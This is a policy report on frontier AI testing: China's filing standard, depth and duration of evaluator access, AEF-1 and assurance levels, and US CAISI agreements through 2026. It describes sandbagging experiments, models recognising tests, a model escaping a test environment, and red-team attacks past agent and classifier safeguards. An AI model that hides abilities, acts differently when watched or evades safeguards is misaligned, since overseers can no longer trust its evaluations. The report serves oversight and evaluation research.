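Neither version of the standard contains a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. The 2024 document included a one-sentence request that companies pay attention to models that might write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, and be cautious about AI that could deceive people or copy itself. It set no test for any of these risks, and the 2025 standard leaves the sentence out.

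A company could include a request for a nerve agent recipe in its question bank, perhaps under "endangering national security". That would test the model's refusals but not its underlying ability, which has to be tested with the safeguards off. The Chinese standard defines a model's output as its original answer, before any further processing, so a company should not be able to pass by adding an outside filter. But the model still has the refusals its developer trained into it, and the standard has no step for eliciting its full ability.

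The pass mark is also a poor fit for dangerous capabilities. A regulator might reasonably accept a chatbot that gives biased or defamatory answers to a tenth of deliberately difficult questions, but it could not sensibly accept a model that gives working instructions for a pathogen one time in ten. Heron, the imaginary model that finds flaws in hospital software, could pass every test in the table, because none of them involves giving it a computer and asking it to break into something.

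Chinese officials do take such dangers seriously. The Straits Times reports that a safety framework issued under CAC's guidance in September 2024 raised the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A 2025 revision added a principle of "preventing loss of control". In May 2026 CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have also started building a safety benchmark for large models, though the concerns it names are data leaks and hallucinations. None of these reports describes a cyber or biological test that a model must pass before its developer can file.

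In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at UK AISI. A company could complete China's filing tests without checking for this kind of behaviour.

Compulsory filing has evidently not led Chinese companies to tell the public much about what their models can do, though they may test the models privately. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says the firm found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch.

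### Political control and the official defence

Critics see the filing system as censorship applied to a new technology. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) places it in the same lineage as the Great Firewall, China's national internet filter, and the controls inside WeChat. The technical documents contain plenty of evidence for this view. They count material that harms the "national image" as a safety risk, and the 2024 version required companies to guide their models towards "positive" content in all conversations. A model that answers a question about Chinese history, as the standard requires, can therefore still fail because of the answer's content. American opponents of pre-release vetting have argued that it would copy Beijing's approach.

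Chinese officials defend the system as a way to let the industry grow safely. The Measures promise "equal emphasis on development and security", and the Cyberspace Administration of China describes filing as a way to promote both innovation and orderly use. The exemption for research and the rapid growth in filings partly support this claim, but they don't indicate how many products companies dropped or weakened to satisfy the regulator.

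Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, makes a different case, which treats control over what chatbots say as part of national security. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes a September 2026 article in which he listed six major risks from AI and put the threat to political and ideological security first. He wrote that hostile groups could use generative AI to fabricate political rumours cheaply and in large quantities. He also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. His argument has some force against mass-produced fabrications, which also worry many democracies, but it is much weaker as a reason to control what a chatbot tells one person who asks about the political system.

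A government could copy the Chinese system's duty to file, minimum samples and written pass marks, but replace the political questions with tests of hacking or biology. Those tests would be harder to produce. A company's ordinary staff can write 2,000 questions about forbidden topics, but finding out whether a model can break into a hospital network takes specialists, time and much closer access to the model.

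## 2024 to 2026: how much access a useful test needs

Testers with only an ordinary chat window can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to do one dangerous thing. Showing that it lacks a dangerous ability, which is the result developers hope for before a launch, is much harder. Testers must rule out that they prompted it poorly, that a filter hid the ability, or that the model did less than it could. Most arguments for deeper access concern showing that an ability is absent.

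Researchers often describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, testers send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model produced them, and white-box access opens up everything inside the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use these labels and treat information about the model and time to test it separately. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define the categories differently. For example, they count seeing the model's written reasoning as grey-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box. A promise of "grey-box access" is therefore unclear unless the company lists what testers will get.

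### What each kind of access can answer

The public interface shows what an ordinary user can get from the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, argues that an audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box access carries less risk than deeper access, and the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. But a public interface exists only after release, so tests through it come too late to inform the launch decision. Even then, usage limits may keep testers from running enough trials.

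Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what someone could do after getting past them. Testers who can switch each filter on and off can also measure how much protection it adds. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model that finds flaws in hospital software, writes a working attack in 40 of 50 attempts with every filter off and in two of 50 with the filters on. The filters help, but an attacker who keeps trying will still succeed.

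Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can help explain a failure. This text may show whether Heron misunderstood the task, refused it or deliberately gave a poor answer. It is incomplete evidence, because models do not always write down what influenced them.

Some testers also want log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. If Heron has a one in 500 chance of starting a forbidden answer, testers can read that probability directly instead of sampling thousands of answers to estimate it.

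Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on chosen examples, shows what an attacker or customer could get it to do with some extra work. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable for testing models that users can fine-tune themselves, including any whose weights are public.

Access to weights and internal activations lets testers look for things that a model's answers do not reveal. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. Testers can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses them to estimate, for instance, whether the model is being deceptive. They can also alter the activations to see whether a hidden ability appears. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors would be very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the full training data. They wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on models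 with private weights.

Reviewers can use documents and staff interviews to learn about the company as well as the model. Records of the training data suggest what dangerous material the model may have learned, and interviews can reveal whether staff followed the company's published release procedure. Companies have given little access of this kind. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is a useful check, but it does not show how thorough the internal tests were.

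### Evidence that access changes the result

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument for deeper access. Charnock and colleagues build on that work and give two main reasons for deeper access. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so their results depend heavily on which prompts they think of. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors. Much of the supporting evidence comes from models with public weights, which any researcher can inspect.

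*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind experiment on what testers gain from extra access to a model. Researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit FAR.AI studied sandbagging, which is when a model hides its true ability during a test. One team trained two of five models to underperform on certain tests and gave the other three odd but harmless habits. A second team of three or four people, who did not know which models were which, had to find the ones that were sandbagging.

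The detection team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on the activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. The more useful result was that the sandbagging models showed their full ability after training on a single correct example of the task.

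Harmless models sometimes improved as well, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had deliberately underperformed. This may not matter much to a government tester, because an official who has to warn hospitals about Heron needs to know what it can do, and can find out later whether it underperformed on purpose.

The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks, but the harmless models' odd habits also triggered them. Seeing the model's internals was therefore less useful here than being allowed to fine-tune it, which Charnock and colleagues class as shallower access.

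The experiment by Taylor and colleagues was small, with one detection team and two sandbagging models built from the same open-weight model, and it offers no statistical guarantees. The researchers deliberately trained the models to sandbag, and they warn that a model that underperformed strategically without being trained to might be harder to restore to full ability. Such a model might also be easier to catch if it wrote out its plan.

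### Too little time and a moving target

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Evaluators have often had much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, using tools they already have. Such testers, they say, lack time to build a test for the specific model or rerun one that broke.

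The published case for longer testing windows rests mostly on testers' experience, so it is hard to say how much a fourth week would add. But a broken test can easily use up a short window. Brundage and colleagues describe software faults that appear only after a benchmark has run for hours, servers that time out on very large models, and usage limits they call "crushingly low".

Testers also cannot be sure the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have updated models during evaluations, invalidating earlier results. Some providers have switched to a weaker or compressed version when their servers were busy, without telling the testers, who have few ways to detect this.

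A longer window can make the problem worse. If Heron's developer hands over a version on 1 February and keeps training it until the launch on 1 March, the testers will have studied a version that nobody will use. Testers can do the slow work on the early version and repeat a sample of the tests on the final one. For deeper audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest building a statistical signature of the tested model and checking it against the model on sale. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous if the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter.

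### Models that recognise a test

Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

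The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger open-weight models recognise tests better, and that the improvement follows a regular curve. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these studies and can probably recognise tests even better.

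A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in one. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could spot a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. They cite Anthropic's report that the share of the time Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. They also cite experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals linked to being tested and found that models' safety-related behaviour changed. Because the researchers intervened on those signals, this is stronger evidence than a model's remarks that recognising a test affects behaviour.

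Those experiments required access to the model's internals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also required it. The paper trained simple probes on six models and found that all six represent test prompts and real prompts differently, with the probes reaching an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Testers with this access could notice that a model had recognised a test even if it never said so, while those with only a chat window would see good behaviour and could not tell whether it would continue outside the test.

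A model's recognition that it is being tested affects some tests more than others. If Heron breaks into a test network, it is capable of doing so, whether or not it thought the network was real. If it declines to attack, or tries and fails, one possible explanation is that it recognised the test. Recognition can also make behaviour worse, because a model may do something harmful if it infers that it is in a simulation with no real consequences.

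### What 300 clean trials show

Even an excellent test of a perfectly honest model leaves a good deal of uncertainty. If testers send Heron 300 harmful requests with its safeguards on and it refuses every one, it might still fail on others, and how often remains uncertain.

Call the true failure rate *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

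(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For 300 trials that is 3/300, or 1%.

So the 300 refusals are compatible with a model that fails once in every hundred requests. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 failures. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in 10,000.

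Real tests usually tell less than this, for several reasons:

- The trials are seldom independent. If the 300 requests are 30 ideas, each reworded ten times, and Heron treats all the rewordings alike, the testers really have 30 trials and the bound rises to about 10%.
- Graders make mistakes. If the person or model that marks the answers misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 2%.
- Long tasks allow few trials. Testers who have time for only ten attempts at a full network attack, all unsuccessful, can't rule out a success rate of about 26%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)
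- The bound covers only requests like the ones in the test. Attackers look for the requests that work, and share them when they find them.

More trials help with the first and third problems if testers vary them enough, but they don't help when a model recognises the test or the developer changes the model afterwards. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds that the same input can produce different answers because of a model's settings or chance, so evaluators have to repeat tests and keep up with updates.

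### Evaluators' minimum conditions

Companies and evaluators usually set the terms of access in private contracts, so readers of two reports often cannot tell whether the testers had comparable access. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, tried to fix this by publishing a common set of terms, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations.

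AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This sensibly ties access to what is being tested, but leaves the company and the tester to negotiate what is sufficient. According to Charnock and colleagues, the standard also recommends that evaluators see, where relevant, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), information about training, internal test results and known weaknesses.

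The standard also requires evaluators to be independent of the developer's organisational and financial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these rules have large gaps. The checklist question covers whether staff on an evaluation currently work for the developer or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently left or have a job offer. For METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No", which was correct even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. This suggests that the question is too narrow. Medical journals commonly ask about interests from the past few years.

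Bak-Coleman also points out that an evaluator may go easy on a company in the hope of testing its next model. Disclosure can't do much about that, because every evaluator that depends on invitations has the same incentive.

The AI Evaluator Forum's public letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, goes further. It responds to calls by frontier companies to place outside evaluators inside their operations, and asks the companies to give these evaluators the same access as their "highly privileged employees", except to customers' sensitive data. Evaluators would keep editorial control, could speak directly to the company's board and could publish their findings after a time-limited process for removing secrets. The letter also calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. It mentions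 AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and says far more work is needed.

### Levels of access and assurance

Other proposals define levels of access, so that readers can tell how much confidence a test report deserves. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. At the lowest, testers get basic information about the model, a version with its safeguards off, access to its reasoning and control over the filters, for at least 20 business days. The middle level adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed account of the company's own test methods. The highest adds full access to the model's internals and complete internal reports, for longer than 20 days. They think companies could already offer the middle level without serious security risks.

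Brundage and colleagues grade audits of a whole company, because a company with a safe product may still use a riskier model internally. They call their grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, control over filters, some internal information | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
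| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

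The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. As of January 2026, it said that auditors could already work at AAL-1, that AAL-2 might be ready by the middle of the year with some investment, and that the top two levels were not yet feasible. The cost figures are rough estimates. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have practical knowledge of the audit market and an interest in its growth.

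The two schemes would examine Heron differently. Under the middle level that Charnock and colleagues propose, testers could train Heron on a few examples of flawed hospital software and see how much better it became at finding similar flaws. AAL-2 auditors might also find out why the company's own tests had missed this ability. They would rerun some of those tests, read the release records and interview the people who approved the launch.

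### Standards bodies and the network of institutes

Official bodies have moved more cautiously. NIST has outlined a general standard for testing AI, which it would pass to international standards organisations as a first draft. After that, it would have no more say over the standard than other contributors. NIST does not expect the draft to prescribe particular test methods, because the methods are changing too quickly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, asked NIST in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models.

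The developers are less specific about when outsiders should get access. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) recognises that these can build confidence in safety claims and add independence, but says its members use them "where appropriate". Each developer can decide what is appropriate unless someone else defines it.

Governments also work through a network of testing institutes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Its first best-practice document, from July 2026, covers only automated evaluations, not red-teaming by specialists or human uplift studies. According to NIST (2026), the document's preliminary consensus came from a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego in December 2025.

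The members have yet to settle some basic questions. According to the AI Security Institute, these include what evaluators should prioritise when money, staff and time are short, which details they should keep private and how flexible a report template should be. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), suggests that evaluators state why they designed a test and which contexts its results apply to. This would help stop a company from presenting a narrow test as proof that a model is safe.

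None of the network's guidance gives testers a right to access a model. A testing institute could follow all of it with access only to the public interface. AEF-1 sets terms between testers and companies, and the two sets of levels describe the depth of access, but all of them depend on a company's agreement.

### Objections from security, secrecy and cost

The most serious objection to deep access is that it could help someone steal a model. A thief with the weights could run the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues accept that testers who can see a model's activations may be able to reconstruct parts of it, in some cases including its weights. Testers who study the filters also learn how to get past them. A malicious tester could use a model with its safeguards turned off to plan a real attack.

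They reply that testers do not need to take away a copy of the model. Testers can send instructions to a model that stays on the developer's servers, or work in the developer's offices on monitored machines. Companies can limit each tester's access to what the task requires and record everything the tester does. These precautions are ordinary in other industries and address much of the objection. More ambitious tools are less mature. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system that hides the model from the testers and the tests from the company, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

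Trade secrets are harder to protect, because people remember what they have seen. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally pass ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues propose using "clean teams", as firms do during mergers. A few people see the confidential material and take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict. Confidentiality agreements help, but a company can use one to suppress an embarrassing result. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore wants companies to limit the agreements' scope and to redact only material that would harm specific interests, such as security or privacy.

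The direct cost of an audit is small for a company that earns billions of dollars a year. Delay and staff time probably matter more, because developers have to supervise testers while preparing a launch. A shared standard would help a little, since both sides could spend less time negotiating.

Who pays also matters, because an evaluator that relies on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. Pooling would weaken the link between a company's payment and an evaluator's report, but evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole unless someone independent ran the fund.

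Any standard test may also soon be out of date, as the joint tests of 2024 already are. Developers can train a model on a test they have seen, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without making it safer. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data.

Testers can keep their questions private and run them where the developer cannot watch, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the classified US benchmark is any good. Under China's system, the questions change every month, but the companies decide how hard they are. A more promising approach is to standardise the access, time and reporting while testers keep changing the questions. Scores from different years would then be harder to compare, but readers would know what the testers had been able to do.

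### What a standard can secure without a law

A voluntary standard can make reports easier to judge. If every report stated which version the testers had, how long they had it and which safeguards were turned off, a reader could see when "no dangerous capability found" was based on, for example, only three days of testing the public product. A company that gave testers less access than its rivals did would have to explain why.

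Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits from companies that want public contracts, and that insurers help fund independent checks on auditors' quality. They also think auditors should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This could work well once an audit is under way, but it wouldn't affect a company that never hires an auditor.

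A voluntary standard cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a launch, and testers who publish a bad result have no right to further access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely "entirely" on tests by companies or by assessors they choose. This slightly overstates the case because CAISI and UK AISI are government bodies, not vendors, though they also need the companies' consent.

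The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessments could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For example, a company might advertise that its evaluators met every item on a checklist, even though they had only four days and no access to a model with its safeguards off. In its letter, the forum asks for its conditions to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". Enforcing them would require either a law or a contract that the company is willing to sign.

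## 2025 to June 2026: US testing agreements with developers

When President Trump revoked the reporting duty in January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but its future was uncertain. Axios reports in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the institute changed greatly early in Trump's term and that observers expected it to shift from making AI safe to speeding up its development.

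### A new name and a narrower mission

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had long used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would stay inside NIST and be the industry's main government contact for testing.

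The U.S. Department of Commerce authorized CAISI, which had begun as a safety institute, to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. CAISI would also compare American models with adversaries' models, check adversaries' models for backdoors and foreign influence, and help industry write voluntary standards. Abroad, it would "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

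Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) described the renaming as a shift away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute as continuing its "core mission under a new name".

MacKenzie was mostly right about testing. The institute had already moved towards national security under President Biden. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce with the military, the intelligence agencies and the nuclear laboratories to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI kept both the taskforce and the agreements. Carvao's worry about public accountability looks more justified now than in 2025, because CAISI later stopped publishing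 most of its findings.

The clearest addition was the work on Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study whether these models repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

### What the companies reported in 2025

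On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. These accounts are the most detailed public descriptions of what the voluntary agreements produced. NIST and the UK institute both referred readers to them.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) uses ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user, as its main American example. OpenAI gave CAISI staff early access so that they could learn how the system was built. They then attacked the released version and found two security flaws. They at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but later found they could get past those protections by also tricking the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the computer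 the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

This is good evidence that government testers can find flaws a company has missed. It is weaker evidence for testing before release, because customers were already using the product when CAISI found the flaws. Early access still helped by giving the testers a head start.

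UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI supplied models without safeguards, unreleased versions of its safeguards and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and switched off individual protections so that they could test the others separately. The teams met roughly weekly. When UK AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and UK AISI tested them again.

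UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, or retraining its filters. OpenAI does not say which changes it made before a launch. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked across many harmful requests, and they set off many warnings while looking for one. OpenAI had turned off its system for banning accounts during the tests, so a real attacker would probably have lost access before finding such an attack.

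The tests with Anthropic covered its "constitutional classifiers", which are filters designed to detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes tested several versions of these filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The testers received models with every level of protection from none to full, documents explaining the safeguards and their known weaknesses, and the filters' real-time scores, which showed whether a failed attack had come close to succeeding.

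The testers found several ways to disguise harmful material or mislead the filters. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and used others to improve its detection. In one case it redesigned the safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack and not others like it. The testers found weaknesses before and after release, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, does not give a date for each fix.

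The companies chose what to disclose and had an interest in presenting the work as a success. But their accounts are specific and include some embarrassing failures, and NIST confirms that CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements. The accounts also show that companies will sometimes give testers deep access even when no law requires it, though that access was uneven. UK AISI spent months on OpenAI's biological safeguards but had far less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

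Neither company reports that a test delayed a launch or that a model proved too dangerous to release. OpenAI argues that ongoing collaboration can achieve more than a single evaluation before launch. That argument is reasonable for filters, which a company can update at any time, but less reasonable for a model whose weights the company plans to publish, or for one with abilities that outside defenders need to prepare for.

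### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill with complex software. Outside defenders needed to prepare for the model, which Anthropic said had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one set of UK AISI's tests, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges.

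Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

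This gave some defenders the head start that supporters of early review want, without a government order. But a private company decided who got it. Anthropic also expected other developers to reach the same capabilities before long, and some of them might be less careful. The government therefore needed a way to see such models early, whoever built them.

The US government's access to Mythos Preview varied by agency. Anthropic said it had briefed senior officials on the model's abilities before announcing it, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Two weeks into April's rush for access, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves, did not have the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CAISI was reportedly testing it. The National Security Agency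 (NSA) was using it, although the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models. The Treasury and the national cyber director were still negotiating access for civilian agencies.

CISA's lack of access may not have been Anthropic's fault. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and Axios could not establish whether turmoil there had slowed its efforts to get the model. Either way, officials' access depended on which agency they worked for and how well it had negotiated.

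CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job that month after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over.

### The agreements of 5 May 2026

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. NIST says the government had renegotiated those partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan. With the new agreements, five leading American developers had agreed to government testing. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* notes that Meta was not part of the announcement.

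According to NIST, the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before public release, often with their safeguards off, assess them again afterward, and do related research with the developers. They also support testing in classified environments, where the government's weapons specialists can check a model's answers against secret material. In 2025, Lutnick had asked CAISI to lead only unclassified evaluations.

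Many of these specialists work outside CAISI, which brings them in through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, set up in 2024. Its first members included the Defense Department and the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST, people from more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. They can join evaluations and give CAISI feedback. Membership evidently did not guarantee access to a model, since CISA was an original member and still lacked access to Mythos Preview in April.

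CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, a substantial number for a small office. Some were of advanced models that remained unreleased, which shows that companies were supplying models early. NIST gives the total directly after describing tests both before and after release, but does not say how many were of each kind. It also does not say how many models or companies the evaluations covered, or whether a two-day check counts the same as a month of work.

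No law required the companies to take part, but they could expect a refusal to make compulsory testing more likely. The announcement came a day after news that the White House was considering some form of advance clearance for new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the leading developers saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps".

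The Commerce Department took the announcement off its website within a week. Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that on 11 May the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's general site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately replied to questions. According to Lawfare, the Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" from the White House.

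The Post also reported a wider dispute between Commerce officials and national security aides over a plan to give the intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). One person called it a "knife fight". The agreements seem to have continued after the page was removed, because two sources later told Transformer that CAISI was still testing frontier models.

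### The June limits on public reports

On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI could continue to test models internally and work with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which relied on unnamed sources.

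The order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified cyber benchmark. Some officials thought this duplicated CAISI's existing work. In her reply to the Journal, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not confirm or explain the pause. She said Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success".

According to Gizmodo, the instruction came as officials grew more worried that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The risk that a detailed report could help an attacker is a reason to remove details, not to withhold every result. Anthropic had already published an extensive account of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, and UK AISI had published test scores for the same model. A short CAISI report with similar figures would have given attackers little new information.

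The pause drew objections from both parties. In a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because other researchers could build on its findings. He also said that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, had also called for a stronger CAISI in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

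Despite the pause, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited this assessment but complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). He asked the department to justify the blocked reports, the deleted web page and the changes of leadership. Fall had resigned in July, after about three months as director.

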